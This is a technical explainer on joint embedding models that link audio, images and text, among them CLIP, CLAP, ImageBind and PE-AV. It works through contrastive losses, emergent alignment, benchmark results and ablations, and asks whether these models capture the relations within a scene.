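# Joint Embedding Models of Audio, Vision and Text, and Whether They Support Grounded Reasoning

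## What is a joint embedding space?

A joint embedding model turns inputs of different kinds, such as photographs, sound recordings and sentences, into lists of numbers that a computer can compare directly. When training has worked, the lists for a recording of barking, a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" are all close to one another. CLIP, the best-known early model, handled images and text. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) joined six kinds of input, and newer models take in audio, video and text together. Such models can search a sound archive from a typed description, or label recordings without any training on the labels.

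A scene also includes relations between the things in it. Someone who sees and hears a dog and a cat in a yard also knows which animal is on the left and which one made the noise. It is unclear whether an embedding, which represents the whole recording as one list of numbers, keeps this information.

### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

A modality is a kind of input, such as audio, images, video, text or depth maps. For each modality, the model has an encoder, a neural network that turns an input into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. That vector is the input's embedding. *CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022), a model of sound and text, used embeddings of 1,024 numbers. During training, its audio encoder compressed five seconds of sound into one such vector. The encoder received the sound as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each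 pitch over time.

Nobody assigned a meaning to the individual numbers in the list. The direction of the whole vector matters, and the usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0 because the vectors are at right angles. Many models scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, which makes the division unnecessary.

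In a joint embedding space, training has aligned the directions that different encoders use for the same concept. An image encoder and an audio encoder trained separately might each place dogs in a consistent direction, but the two directions would be unrelated, even if both encoders produced vectors with the same number of dimensions.

### The contrastive loss

This training uses pairs of inputs that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption, or a video frame and the sound from the same moment. It must pull the vectors for each pair together and push the vectors for mismatched inputs apart. *See, Hear, and Read* (Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba, 2017) points out that a network trained only to pull pairs together could do so perfectly by producing the same vector for every input. Training works by reducing a quantity called a loss, and a loss that both pulls matched pairs together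 and pushes mismatched ones apart is called a contrastive loss.

The usual choice is InfoNCE. The name comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who set the task up as multiple choice: given one input, pick its true partner out of N candidates. For a batch of N image-audio pairs, the loss for image i is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

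Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and recording j, so sᵢᵢ is the similarity of the true pair. The sum Σⱼ runs over all N recordings in the batch, including the correct one, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct recording, and the loss falls to 0 as that probability approaches 1. The temperature τ is a small positive number that sets how much a given difference in similarity affects that probability. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still uses this form of the loss, with cosine similarity and a temperature.

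A small batch shows the arithmetic. Take three pairs (a dog and a bark, a cat and a meow, a train and its horn), a temperature of 0.1, and these made-up similarities:

| | bark | meow | train horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a dog | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| photo of a cat | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| photo of a train | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

For the dog photo, dividing by 0.1 gives 5, 4 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to 205.7. The bark's share is 148.4/205.7, or 0.72, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.33. The same steps give 0.35 for the cat photo. The train photo's result is only 0.01 because no other sound is close to it. The average over the three images is 0.23.

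So far, the calculation has only compared each image with all the sounds. The columns compare each sound with all the images, and they give a loss of 0.14 for the bark, 0.01 for the horn and 0.70 for the meow, an average of 0.29. The meow's loss is high because it is exactly as close to the dog photo as to the cat photo. The rows don't reveal this fault, because the cat photo is closer to the meow than to the bark. CLIP and its relatives therefore use a symmetric loss, which averages the two directions and gives 0.26 here. The next training step would adjust the encoders to move the meow towards the cat photo and away from the dog photo.

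A loss of 0.26 is well below log 3, or 1.10, which a model would score if it gave every pairing the same similarity. Van den Oord and colleagues proved that, on average, the information the two inputs share is at least log N minus the loss, where N is the batch size. With a batch of three, this bound can never establish more than 1.10 units of shared information, however well the model does, which is one argument for large batches.

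The loss also depends on the temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 reduces the dog photo's loss from 0.33 to 0.13 with no change in the similarities, while the tied meow's loss stays at about 0.69. CLIP learned its temperature during training, whereas Girdhar and colleagues got their best audio results with a fixed temperature of 0.05.

Any feature that separates the right partner from the others in the batch lowers the loss. In the batch above, the kind of thing that makes each sound is enough to identify its partner.

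### Classification and retrieval

Once the space has been learned, it can be used to classify inputs without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each one into an embedding. The image encoder embeds the picture, and the predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. The user can add a class by writing another text.

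The wording has some effect. Elizalde and colleagues tried several phrasings on ESC-50, a standard collection of 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes. Accuracy was 81.2% with the bare class name, 82.6% with "this is a sound of" before the name, and 78.6% with "i can hear". Sentences are used partly because training captions are mostly sentences, and partly because a single word can be ambiguous. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, gives the example of "boxer", which is a breed of dog in one dataset, but which an encoder given only that word could just as easily represent as an athlete.

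To search a collection, the system encodes every stored item once, encodes the query when it arrives, and ranks the items by their cosine similarity to the query. Recall@k, or R@k, is the share of queries whose correct match is among the first k results. In *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reported an R@1 of 36.7%, an R@5 of 70.9% and an R@10 of 83.2% for a model of sound and text searching for recordings by caption in the AudioCaps dataset. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, gives each relevant result a credit that shrinks with the logarithm of its rank, then divides the total by that of a perfect ordering. If there is only one correct match, the score is 1 when it ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks third.

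### From CLIP to CLAP

The idea of one space for sight, sound and language is older than CLIP. Aytar and colleagues trained a network on more than a year of sound from Flickr videos and on millions of sentences describing images. They used a margin loss, an older loss related to InfoNCE. Their data paired sound and text with images, but not with each other. The network still learned to link sound and text through images, though rather weakly. When it searched for a sound from a sentence, the right one had a median rank of about 135, against 500 by chance. For images and sounds, which were paired directly in training, the median rank was about 48.

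Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP at a much larger scale than earlier models. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder on them with the symmetric loss, in batches of 32,768 pairs. The best version reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of photo classification. This matched the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled examples.

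Two groups added sound within the year. *AudioCLIP* (Guzhov, Raue and colleagues, 2021) attached an audio encoder to CLIP and added two more loss terms, one between text and audio and one between images and audio. The group trained it on AudioSet, about 1.8 million short YouTube clips, using the names of the sound classes as text. Training the audio encoder alone gave a zero-shot accuracy of 69.4% on ESC-50. Training all three encoders together gave 68.6% and lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 40.5% to 21.8%, so adding a modality can damage the existing alignment between images and text.

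Wu, Seetharaman and colleagues (2021), in *Wav2CLIP*, added audio to CLIP without changing CLIP itself. They ran its image encoder on the frames of five seconds of video, averaged the 150 resulting embeddings, and trained an audio encoder to match that average from the soundtrack. Averaging discards the order of the frames. Because CLIP had already aligned images with text, matching audio to images also linked it to text. Accuracy on ESC-50 was only 41.4%, and the errors suggest that the audio embeddings reflected visual distinctions. The model had trouble telling singing from speech, which the researchers attributed to both showing a human face on video. It did better with places that sound alike but look different, such as an airport and a shopping mall.

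CLAP dropped images and paired sound with text directly. Elizalde and colleagues trained it on 128,010 captioned recordings, and it reached the 82.6% on ESC-50 given above, slightly more than the 81% that human listeners score. But in one test of recognising which of six emotions a speaker was expressing, it scored 17.8%, barely above chance. The researchers blamed captions that rarely describe speech. A second model called CLAP, from Wu, Chen and colleagues, reached 91.0% on ESC-50 after training on 633,526 pairs and on AudioSet clips whose labels a language model had expanded into captions.

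The models behind the climb from 41.4% to 91.0% differ in their encoders and amount of data as well as in their use of direct sound-text pairs, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of those pairs. A cleaner test within the first CLAP shows that good encoders for each modality do not align by themselves. Accuracy was 55.6% when both encoders were frozen and only the final step into the shared space was trained, and it rose to 82.6% when the encoders were trained as well.

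Newer models now perform considerably better than all of these. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (Vyas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) raised the best R@1 for text-to-audio retrieval on AudioCaps from 35.4% to 45.8%. *MAEB* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 audio models, and the best variant of CLAP still ranked fourth overall and Wav2CLIP fourteenth. On retrieval between sound and text, however, that CLAP variant averaged 9.8%, against 50.3% for the top model, which its developers had adapted from a multimodal language model. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark includes speech in many languages, on which models of CLAP's type score near chance.

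### Two meanings of "binding", and a dog and a cat

Researchers in this field use the word "binding" for two different things. In the name ImageBind, it means modality binding, which is placing several modalities in one joint embedding space. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but Not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) uses it for attribute binding, which is assigning each property to the right object, as in telling "red cube and blue sphere" from "blue cube and red sphere". A model can succeed at modality binding but fail at attribute binding. CLIP, for example, joins images and text well but chooses between two such captions at close to chance.

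An example can help distinguish the other terms. In one scene, a barking dog stands to the left of a silent cat. In another, a silent dog stands to the right of a meowing cat. The animals are the same, but they have swapped places and a different one is making noise.

Coarse matching means matching inputs by which things they contain, regardless of how those things are related. It is enough to connect the first recording with the word "dog" and to tell the two recordings apart, since one contains a bark and the other a meow. It doesn't help with the photographs, because each shows one dog and one cat, unless an open mouth shows which animal is making the noise.

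Grounding means tying a word or a sound to the particular object, place or moment it refers to. In the first scene, grounding the bark means tying it to the animal on the left and to the second or two when that animal barks.

Compositional reasoning uses how the parts combine, including their attributes, relations and order, and also what is absent. In the silent cat example, it takes both the photograph and the recording to establish that a cat was there and kept quiet. The photograph shows a cat but cannot show that it is silent, and the recording contains no meow but also no sign that a cat was there.

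These two scenes are too easy to tell apart for a strict test because a bark and a meow sound so different. A stricter test uses a hard negative, a wrong candidate that differs from the right one in a single respect. "A silent dog to the left of a barking cat" contains exactly the same words as the true description of the first scene, in a different order. "A barking dog to the right of a silent cat" changes only the position, which can't be heard in an ordinary single-channel recording, so the model needs the picture to rule it out. A model that does only coarse matching would rate both captions about as close to the first scene as the true one.

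## How does ImageBind connect six modalities using only pairs with images?

Six modalities can form 15 different pairs. Learning every pair directly would require data such as sound recordings matched with depth maps, or depth maps matched with motion-sensor readings, and no large dataset exists for most of these combinations. Pairs that include an image are much easier to find. Web pages place text beside pictures, videos come with sound, and some cameras also record depth, heat or movement. ImageBind, which Girdhar and colleagues built at Meta, learns only from the five pairs that include images. Any alignment within the other ten pairs, such as sound with text, has to result from training on those five.

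Images are ImageBind's anchor modality, to which training aligns all the others. Wav2CLIP had already added audio to CLIP by training an audio encoder to match CLIP's fixed image encoder. ImageBind extended the idea to depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings.

### Two frozen encoders and four new ones

ImageBind takes its image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP that had already learned from billions of captioned images. The encoders have 630 million and 302 million parameters, respectively. Both stay frozen, or unchanged, during ImageBind's training, which protects their existing alignment. AudioCLIP lost almost half of its ImageNet accuracy when its developers trained all three encoders together, whereas ImageBind keeps OpenCLIP's 77.7%.

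Only the encoders for audio, depth, thermal images and motion are new. The first three are Vision Transformers, networks that cut a picture into small square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and repeatedly update every vector using the others. A sound can go through such a network because its spectrogram is also a two-dimensional grid. Girdhar and colleagues computed the energy of two seconds of sound in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives a grid of 128 by 200. The patches are 16 cells wide and start 10 cells apart, so they overlap and form 12 rows of 19. At this stage the network still has separate information about each tenth of a second, but by the end it has compressed all 228 patches into one vector. For a longer recording, the system takes several two-second windows, such as three for a five-second ESC-50 clip.

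ImageBind takes depth maps as single-channel images in which nearer surfaces have larger values. Thermal images also have one channel. The motion data consist of 2,000 accelerometer and gyroscope readings over five seconds, and a smaller six-layer Transformer processes them.

ImageBind represents a video with two frames from a two-second clip. The image encoder expects a single picture, so Girdhar and colleagues extended its first layer to accept two. The usual way to do this is to copy the layer's original weights for each frame and halve them, so the layer averages the frames and swapping them would not change the embedding. Even with some other weighting, a frozen encoder trained on still pictures has not learned to interpret changes between frames.

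The four new encoders learned from very different amounts of data:

| New modality | Paired images | Amount | Batch size | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | YouTube videos (AudioSet) | about 2 million clips | 2,048 | 0.05 |
| Depth | indoor scenes (SUN RGB-D) | about 5,000 pairs | 512 | 0.2 |
| Thermal | streets in low light (LLVIP) | 12,025 pairs | 512 | 0.1 |
| Motion | wearable cameras (Ego4D) | 510,142 clips | 512 | 0.2 |

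Training used only the fact that a sound and some frames came from the same video, not AudioSet's class labels. This signal is noisy because many people add music or narration to the videos they upload. In *ACAV100M*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2021) had people check samples of clips. The reviewers judged that sound and picture corresponded in about 66% of the AudioSet clips and 84% of those from VGGSound, a smaller collection of YouTube clips. If the AudioSet sample is typical, about a third of ImageBind's audio training pairs match a sound with a picture that has little to do with it.

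### What happens in one training step

Each batch contains one kind of pair. For sound, the system draws 2,048 videos and takes two frames and two seconds of soundtrack from each. The frozen image encoder turns the frames into a vector, and the audio encoder does the same for the sound. The encoders' outputs can differ in length, so each encoder ends in a linear projection, a learned matrix that converts its output to the size of the shared space. The system then scales every vector to length 1 and computes the cosine similarity between each video's frames and every soundtrack in the batch, 4.2 million similarities in all.

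The training step calculates the symmetric InfoNCE loss from these cosines. At a temperature of 0.05, a recording with a cosine of 0.3 to an image gets about 400 times the weight of a recording with a cosine of 0. The step then slightly adjusts the audio encoder and its projection. The image vectors stay fixed, so the audio vectors move towards them.

No training batch pairs a recording with a sentence, yet after training a user can type "a dog barking" and rank recordings by their similarity to the text. Girdhar and colleagues call this emergent alignment, in which two modalities that were never paired in training become aligned because each was aligned with images. Training moves the embeddings of barks towards those of dog pictures, and OpenCLIP had already placed the word "dog" near such pictures, so barks and the word tend to be close together.

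### Why emergent alignment is not guaranteed

Modalities aligned with the same anchor tend to align with one another, but not always. Cicchetti, Grassucci and colleagues (2024), in *Gramian Multimodal Representation Learning and Alignment*, object that models of this type align each modality with the anchor without ensuring that the others align with each other. A short calculation shows how weakly alignment with the anchor constrains alignment between the other modalities.

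Take an image, a recording and a sentence whose vectors i, a and t all have length 1, and suppose that the recording and the sentence both have cosine c with the image, where c is at least 0. Each of the two vectors then splits into a part along the image's direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

a = c·i + r and t = c·i + s

The remainders r and s both have length √(1 − c²). Multiplying out gives the cosine between recording and sentence:

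a·t = c² + r·s

The image fixes the first term but not the second, which can range from −(1 − c²), when the remainders point in opposite directions, to 1 − c², when they coincide. The audio-text cosine can therefore be anything from 2c² − 1 to 1. Schubert (2021) proved the general version, in which the two cosines may differ, in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*. This bound follows because the angle between two vectors is at most the sum of their angles to a third.

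| Cosine of each with the image | Angle of each to the image | Largest possible audio-text angle | Lowest possible audio-text cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 51.7° | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 91.1° | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 60.0° | 120.0° | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 72.5° | 145.1° | −0.82 |

If the recording and the sentence each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the image, they must also be fairly similar to each other. Their cosine similarity to each other is no longer guaranteed to be positive when their similarities to the image are below about 0.71.

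ImageBind's cosines fall at the bottom of this table. *Temporally Aligned Audio for Video with Autoregression* (Viertola, Iashin and Rahtu, 2024) used ImageBind to remove VGGSound clips whose sound didn't fit the picture. Of 155,591 training clips, 77,265 passed a cosine threshold of 0.3 and 33,225 passed 0.4, so a typical real video has a cosine of about 0.3 between its frames and its soundtrack. If a caption had the same cosine with the frames, the caption and the soundtrack could point in almost opposite directions.

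*Audible World Models* (2026), a paper on generated sound for 3D scenes, reports average ImageBind cosine similarities over 80 scenes of 0.262 between image and sound and 0.220 between text and sound. The text-sound average is nearly as high, although ImageBind never trained on text paired with sound. This average alone doesn't show that ImageBind matches the right texts and sounds, because mismatched pairs might score just as high.

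Retrieval depends only on how the cosines rank. Suppose the embeddings of a dog photo and a cat photo are at right angles. A bark has a cosine of 0.3 with the dog photo and 0.1 with the cat photo. The word "dog" has the same two cosines, while the word "cat" has 0.1 with the dog photo and 0.3 with the cat photo. If the parts of the bark and word embeddings that lie outside the plane of the two photo embeddings are all at right angles to one another, the cosine between the bark and "dog" is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.10. The cosine between the bark and "cat" is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.06. Both are tiny, but the ranking is correct. A search for "dog" would likewise rank the bark above a meow that had the same cosines with the photos as the word "cat".

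The contrastive loss also doesn't depend on the overall level of similarity. Adding 0.2 to every similarity in a batch would leave the loss unchanged, because only the differences between candidates matter. In an experiment with depth maps, training on these differences worked better than making each depth vector copy the vector of its image, which is the most direct objective since the image vectors never move. Girdhar and colleagues got 25.2% accuracy in recognising scenes from depth alone with copying, 31.7% with the contrastive loss, and 29.0% with both.

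The example also shows how emergent alignment can fail. A change of just a few hundredths in the remainders would rank "cat" above "dog" for that bark. It helps that unrelated directions are usually close to right angles in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but training never compares the remainder of a sound with that of a sentence. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the alignment is good enough.

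### The scores in 2023

ImageBind reached 66.9% accuracy on ESC-50, within two points of AudioCLIP's 68.6%, without training on any pairs of sound and text. This is the clearest evidence that alignment through images works. However, ESC-50 is a fairly easy test. On VGGSound, which has 309 classes, ImageBind reached 27.8%, compared with 52.5% for a specialist model trained on the labels.

Finding a particular recording from its caption proved harder still. The table compares ImageBind with AVFIC, an earlier model that learned from automatically collected pairs of sound and text, and with a supervised model for this task:

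| Model | AudioCaps R@1 | AudioCaps R@10 | Clotho R@1 | Clotho R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 9.3 | 42.3 | 6.0 | 28.4 |
| AVFIC | 8.7 | 37.7 | 3.0 | 17.5 |
| Supervised model | 24.3 | 72.1 | 12.6 | 45.4 |

Random guessing would give an R@1 of about 0.1% on both datasets, which have 796 and 1,045 test recordings. ImageBind scores far higher, and it even beats a model trained on noisy sound-text pairs, but it still ranks the wrong recording first more than nine times out of ten. Its higher score on AudioCaps may be partly because AudioCaps takes its clips from AudioSet, the source of ImageBind's audio training data, while Clotho's recordings come from a different website.

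Girdhar and colleagues also measured whether sound helps in finding videos, using the usual 1,000-video test from MSR-VTT, a set of captioned videos. Searching by the frames alone ranked the correct video first (R@1) 36.1% of the time, and searching by the soundtrack alone did so 6.8% of the time. Combining the two raised R@1 to 36.8%, or seven more correct answers in 1,000 than frames alone. The researchers weighted the combined embedding 95% video and 5% audio because those weights performed best, and such tuning could account for part of a gain this small. Either the captions rarely depend on sound or the audio embedding adds little that the frames lack, but this test can't show which.

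The other new modalities gave mixed results. On one set of indoor depth maps, ImageBind recognised the type of room 54.0% of the time, compared with 41.9% for OpenCLIP, which was given the same maps as greyscale images. From motion readings alone, ImageBind identified the right activity out of 108 in 25.0% of cases, where chance is below 1%. With thermal images, it distinguished people from background only 63.4% of the time, where chance is 50%.

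These figures are dated, and newer models have beaten the audio scores by a wide margin. The paper also includes demonstrations without scores. In one, the embeddings of a picture and a sound are added together and used to search for images. In another, an object detector finds a dog when prompted with a bark.

### What the ablations reveal

An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a system to find out how much that part matters. For these experiments, Girdhar and colleagues used smaller encoders, a shorter training run and one fifth of ESC-50 (400 recordings), so the baseline is lower, at 56.7%. One percentage point is four recordings, and the standard error of a score near 57% is about 2.5 points.

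| Change from the baseline | ESC-50 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Four times as many passes through the data | 62.9% |
| Larger image and text encoders | 60.3% |
| Sound and frames from different moments | 55.7% |
| Two-layer projection instead of a linear one | 51.0% |
| Temperature of 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 45.4% |
| Batches of 512 instead of about 2,000 | 39.4% |
| Strong distortion of the video frames | 22.6% |

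The larger image encoder improved sound recognition by 3.6 points, even though the audio encoder and its training data stayed the same. Girdhar and colleagues conclude that stronger visual features improve the binding of the other modalities. This fits the method, because a better image encoder gives the audio encoder better targets. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of vision. The small image encoder came from CLIP and the large one from OpenCLIP, and each came with its own text encoder, which is also used to classify the sounds.

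An image encoder can classify photographs well and still be a poor anchor for other modalities. In a separate experiment, the researchers used DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet's labels rather than captions, as the frozen image encoder and trained a text encoder to go with it. DeiT reached 74.4% on ImageNet, but the audio encoder aligned with it reached only 25.0% on ESC-50. DINO, which learned from images without labels, gave better results than DeiT for both sound and depth. What the image encoder has learned to represent evidently matters in ways that accuracy on photographs doesn't measure.

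Strongly distorting the frames, by altering the pictures and blanking out parts of them, hurt performance the most. Girdhar and colleagues think this made sounds too difficult to match with frames. Larger batches helped only up to a point, and doubling the batch size from about 2,000 to about 4,000 lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 53.9%. For depth, the best batch size tried was 512, and they suggest this was because the dataset was small and uniform.

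The result on timing is the most relevant to whether the model learns how a scene fits together. Taking the sound and the frames from different moments lowered accuracy on ESC-50 by one point, or about four recordings, which is well within the range of chance. Timing may still matter for understanding a scene, because ESC-50 doesn't test it. Each five-second recording has one label, such as "dog" or "rain", so a model can get full marks without any idea of when the sound occurred. Also, two moments a few seconds apart in the same video usually contain the same things. If a dog is on screen at the fourth second, it is probably still there at the eighth, so mismatched moments still teach the encoder that barks go with dogs.

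For depth, by contrast, scene recognition accuracy fell from 26.7% to 16.0% when the depth map and the photograph showed different parts of a room. Two crops of a room can contain different furniture, so here the misalignment did change which things were present.

### What a frozen image target leaves out

The audio encoder learns about a recording only through the vector that the frozen encoder produces for the accompanying frames. If the dog and the cat in the yard both have their mouths closed in the two frames, the image vector is the same whichever of them made the noise. Over many videos, the audio encoder can still learn to associate barks with dogs, because barks occur with dogs more often than with cats. But it gains nothing in training from keeping differences that don't show in the frames. Two barks followed by a pause would have the same target as a pause followed by two barks,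 and a quiet bark would have the same target as a loud one.

OpenCLIP's image encoder learned to pick out the right caption for a picture, so its training did little to preserve details that captions rarely mention. The new audio encoder learns to match the resulting image vectors, so it picks up the same bias.

*Anchors Aweigh! Sail for Optimal Unified Multi-Modal Representations* (Jeong, Namgung and colleagues, 2024) states this limit mathematically. The paper treats training as maximising the mutual information between the frozen image embedding and the new embedding, which is a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It proves that if the image embedding carries less than some amount of information about the image, it also shares less than that amount with the audio embedding. For example, suppose the frozen encoder can distinguish only eight equally likely kinds of scene, which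 is three bits of information, while the soundtracks fall into 64 equally likely kinds, which is six bits. The loss can reward at most three of those six bits, however long training continues.

A better image encoder raises this limit, which is consistent with the 3.6-point gain above. But even with a perfect image encoder, training could capture at most what sound and image have in common. Jeong and colleagues point out that the objective contains no term for information that belongs to the sound alone, or for information that sound shares with text but not with images. The word "loudly" in "a dog barks loudly" is an example of the second kind, because loudness is easy to hear but hard to see in a photograph.

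The proof concerns the information that training rewards, but an encoder may retain more. Girdhar and colleagues trained simple classifiers on ImageBind's audio embeddings with only a few labelled examples per class, and these did as well as or better than a supervised audio model of the same size. So the embeddings contain plenty of information about the kind of sound. The task was again ESC-50, so the result doesn't show whether they also contain information about the order, loudness or position of sounds.

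In *LiveAudio*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared systems that generate sound for silent videos. They used ImageBind's cosine similarity to judge whether the sound suited the picture, and a separate synchronisation network to measure timing errors. The two measures ranked the systems differently. Omni2Sound had the highest ImageBind score, 0.338 against LiveAudio's 0.323, but its timing error was larger, at 0.501 against 0.395. Among the weaker systems, AudioX scored higher than FRIEREN on ImageBind, 0.250 against 0.228, but its timing error was also larger, at 1.213 against 0.849.

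## How do newer models connect audio, vision and text?

ImageBind links sound with text only through images, and its audio encoder can learn only what the frozen image vectors encode. Researchers have since tried three ways around these limits. Some used a different modality as the anchor instead of images, or joined trained models that shared a modality. Others trained directly on many combinations of sound, pictures and text. A third group started with a language model that already accepted images and sound, had it process the whole input together, and reduced the result to one vector only at the end.

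### Changing the anchor

LanguageBind uses text as its anchor. Its audio encoder learns from recordings paired with descriptions and its video encoder from videos paired with descriptions, so the model is trained directly on matching sound with text, unlike ImageBind. Any alignment between sound and video has to arise indirectly, through text.

Vyas and colleagues ran both models through the same tests. These are the R@1 scores for finding the right recording in AudioCaps, whose recordings come from videos:

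| Query | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 6.6 | 19.7 |
| Video without its sound | 51.3 | 9.1 |

Each model did much better on the combination it had trained on, so changing the anchor seems to have changed which combination is weak without removing the weakness. The anchor may not be the only reason, since the two models also differ in their encoders and data, and ImageBind's training clips come from the same collection as AudioCaps. But the pattern held on VGGSound, where ImageBind found the right sound for a video 10.8% of the time and LanguageBind did so 1.6% of the time.

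UniBind, from 2024, aligns all its input modalities with reference points built from descriptions generated by language models, rather than using one of the modalities as the anchor.

### Joining finished models

C-MCR (2023) connects CLIP and CLAP without training new encoders. Both models embed text, so any sentence has a vector in each model's space. C-MCR trains small networks that map these two vectors to the same place in a new space. The same networks map CLIP's image vectors and CLAP's audio vectors into that space, so no training pairs of images and sounds are needed. FreeBind builds on this idea to merge more specialised spaces into ImageBind's.

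OmniBind uses several encoders for each modality. Its three versions, described in *EBind* (Broadbent, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), have 7 to 30 billion parameters and a routing network that sets how much weight each encoder gets. Broadbent, Cohen and colleagues built their own model, EBind, in response to this complexity. It has one frozen encoder per modality and 1.8 billion parameters in all, and it covers text, images, video, audio and 3D point clouds. Only two small networks are trained. These projectors, with 4.2 million parameters each, convert the outputs of the audio and point-cloud encoders. Because the encoders never change, the developers could compute all the embeddings once and store them, and training then took less than four hours on a single graphics processor.

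Broadbent and colleagues put most of their effort into the data, which has three parts:

- **Automatic matches.** They collected 6.7 million captions and used existing embedding models to find the nearest image, video, recording and point cloud for each one.
- **Human checks.** For 332,000 captions, people judged three retrieved candidates each as a match, a partial match or no match.
- **Existing captions.** Another 3.4 million items came from datasets that already had captions, including videos with their own soundtracks.

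The training loss uses the human judgements. Let q be the probability the model gives a pair, calculated over the batch as in InfoNCE. The target p is 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match, and the loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). If the model gives a pair a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for a match, 0.92 for a partial match and 1.61 for no match. An existing model ranked many of the wrong candidates near the top, so rejecting them takes finer distinctions than rejecting random items from the batch.

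EBind often outperformed models 4 to 17 times its size, which is good evidence for the value of careful data. But its design limits how well it can represent relations within a scene. It uses ImageBind's audio encoder, and a projector that receives only the finished embedding cannot restore information the encoder discarded. The vision encoder embeds eight frames of a video separately and averages the results, so reordering those frames would not change the embedding. The automatic matches also contain the errors of the models that made them. If those models match a caption about a barking dog and a silent cat with any recording of barking, EBind learns to do the same.

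### PE-AV: ten kinds of pairs

Vyas and colleagues at Meta argue that a model with a single anchor struggles with tasks that don't involve that anchor, and that some pairs of modalities have far more data than others. They therefore trained their model, PE-AV (Perception Encoder Audiovisual), directly on nearly every combination of audio, vision and text. Few existing clips had descriptions of the sound, the picture and both together, so they generated these descriptions for about 100 million clips.

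Good automatic captions for video were available, but those for sound were poor. The researchers therefore ran two audio captioning models on each clip and used a CLAP-style model to score how well each caption fitted the sound. For one clip of a steam train, a caption describing a train chugging along and a steam whistle scored 0.50, while one describing a person using a wrench on a typewriter scored −0.08. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then wrote new descriptions using both captions, their scores as "low", "medium" or "high", and a caption of the video. In a blind comparison of about 50 clips, people preferred Llama's audio caption to that of EnCLAP, the better-known of the two captioners, in 65.2% of cases and found it worse in 6.5%.

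In this first round, Llama worked only from text. If a video shows two dogs and one barks, the captions Llama received may not identify which, so a description that named one would be a guess. In a second round, the researchers trained a captioning model that processed the sound and picture directly, using an early version of PE-AV as its encoder. They also added speech transcripts to some captions.

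The final model has separate encoders, or towers, for sound, video and text, plus a fusion encoder for sound and video together. For a 30-second clip, it works as follows:

1. A frame encoder turns each of the 900 video frames into one vector, and an audio compressor turns the soundtrack into 750 vectors, 25 for each second.
2. A Transformer processes the sequence of audio vectors and another processes the frame vectors. Each sequence has an extra position that collects a summary, which becomes the embedding.
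3. For the fused embedding, the system joins each audio vector to the frame vector closest to it in time. The fusion encoder then processes the 750 combined vectors and produces its own summary.

The fusion encoder could therefore learn that a dog's mouth opened just when a bark began. However, the model reduces each frame to a single vector before combining it with the sound, so the fusion encoder can connect the bark with the animal on the left only if that vector still encodes which animal had its mouth open and where it was.

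The loss also differs from InfoNCE in that the model classifies each combination separately as a match or not, rather than picking the right partner from a batch. The probability of a match is σ(αs + β), where s is the similarity, α and β are learned for each kind of pair, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. With α = 10 and β = −5, a similarity of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the two inputs belong together and 1.31 if they don't. Unlike with InfoNCE, adding the same amount to every similarity would change the loss unless β changed to compensate.

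The first training stage used 92 million clips and eight kinds of pairs. Six of these matched the audio, video and fused embeddings each with two types of caption, one describing the sound and the other describing sound and picture together. The other two matched video with captions of the picture, and audio with video. A shorter second stage on 32 million clips added two kinds of pairs in which the query includes a caption. One matched video plus a caption of the sound with audio, which someone could use to find music for a film clip by describing the mood. The other matched audio plus a caption of the picture with video.

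#### What the extra pairs contributed

To test whether the extra pairs helped, Vyas and colleagues trained smaller models on one to eight kinds of pair. The average score across nine tests rose from 19.0 with one kind (audio with audio captions) to 43.2 with all eight. They conclude that training on more kinds of pair strengthens the alignment between modalities.

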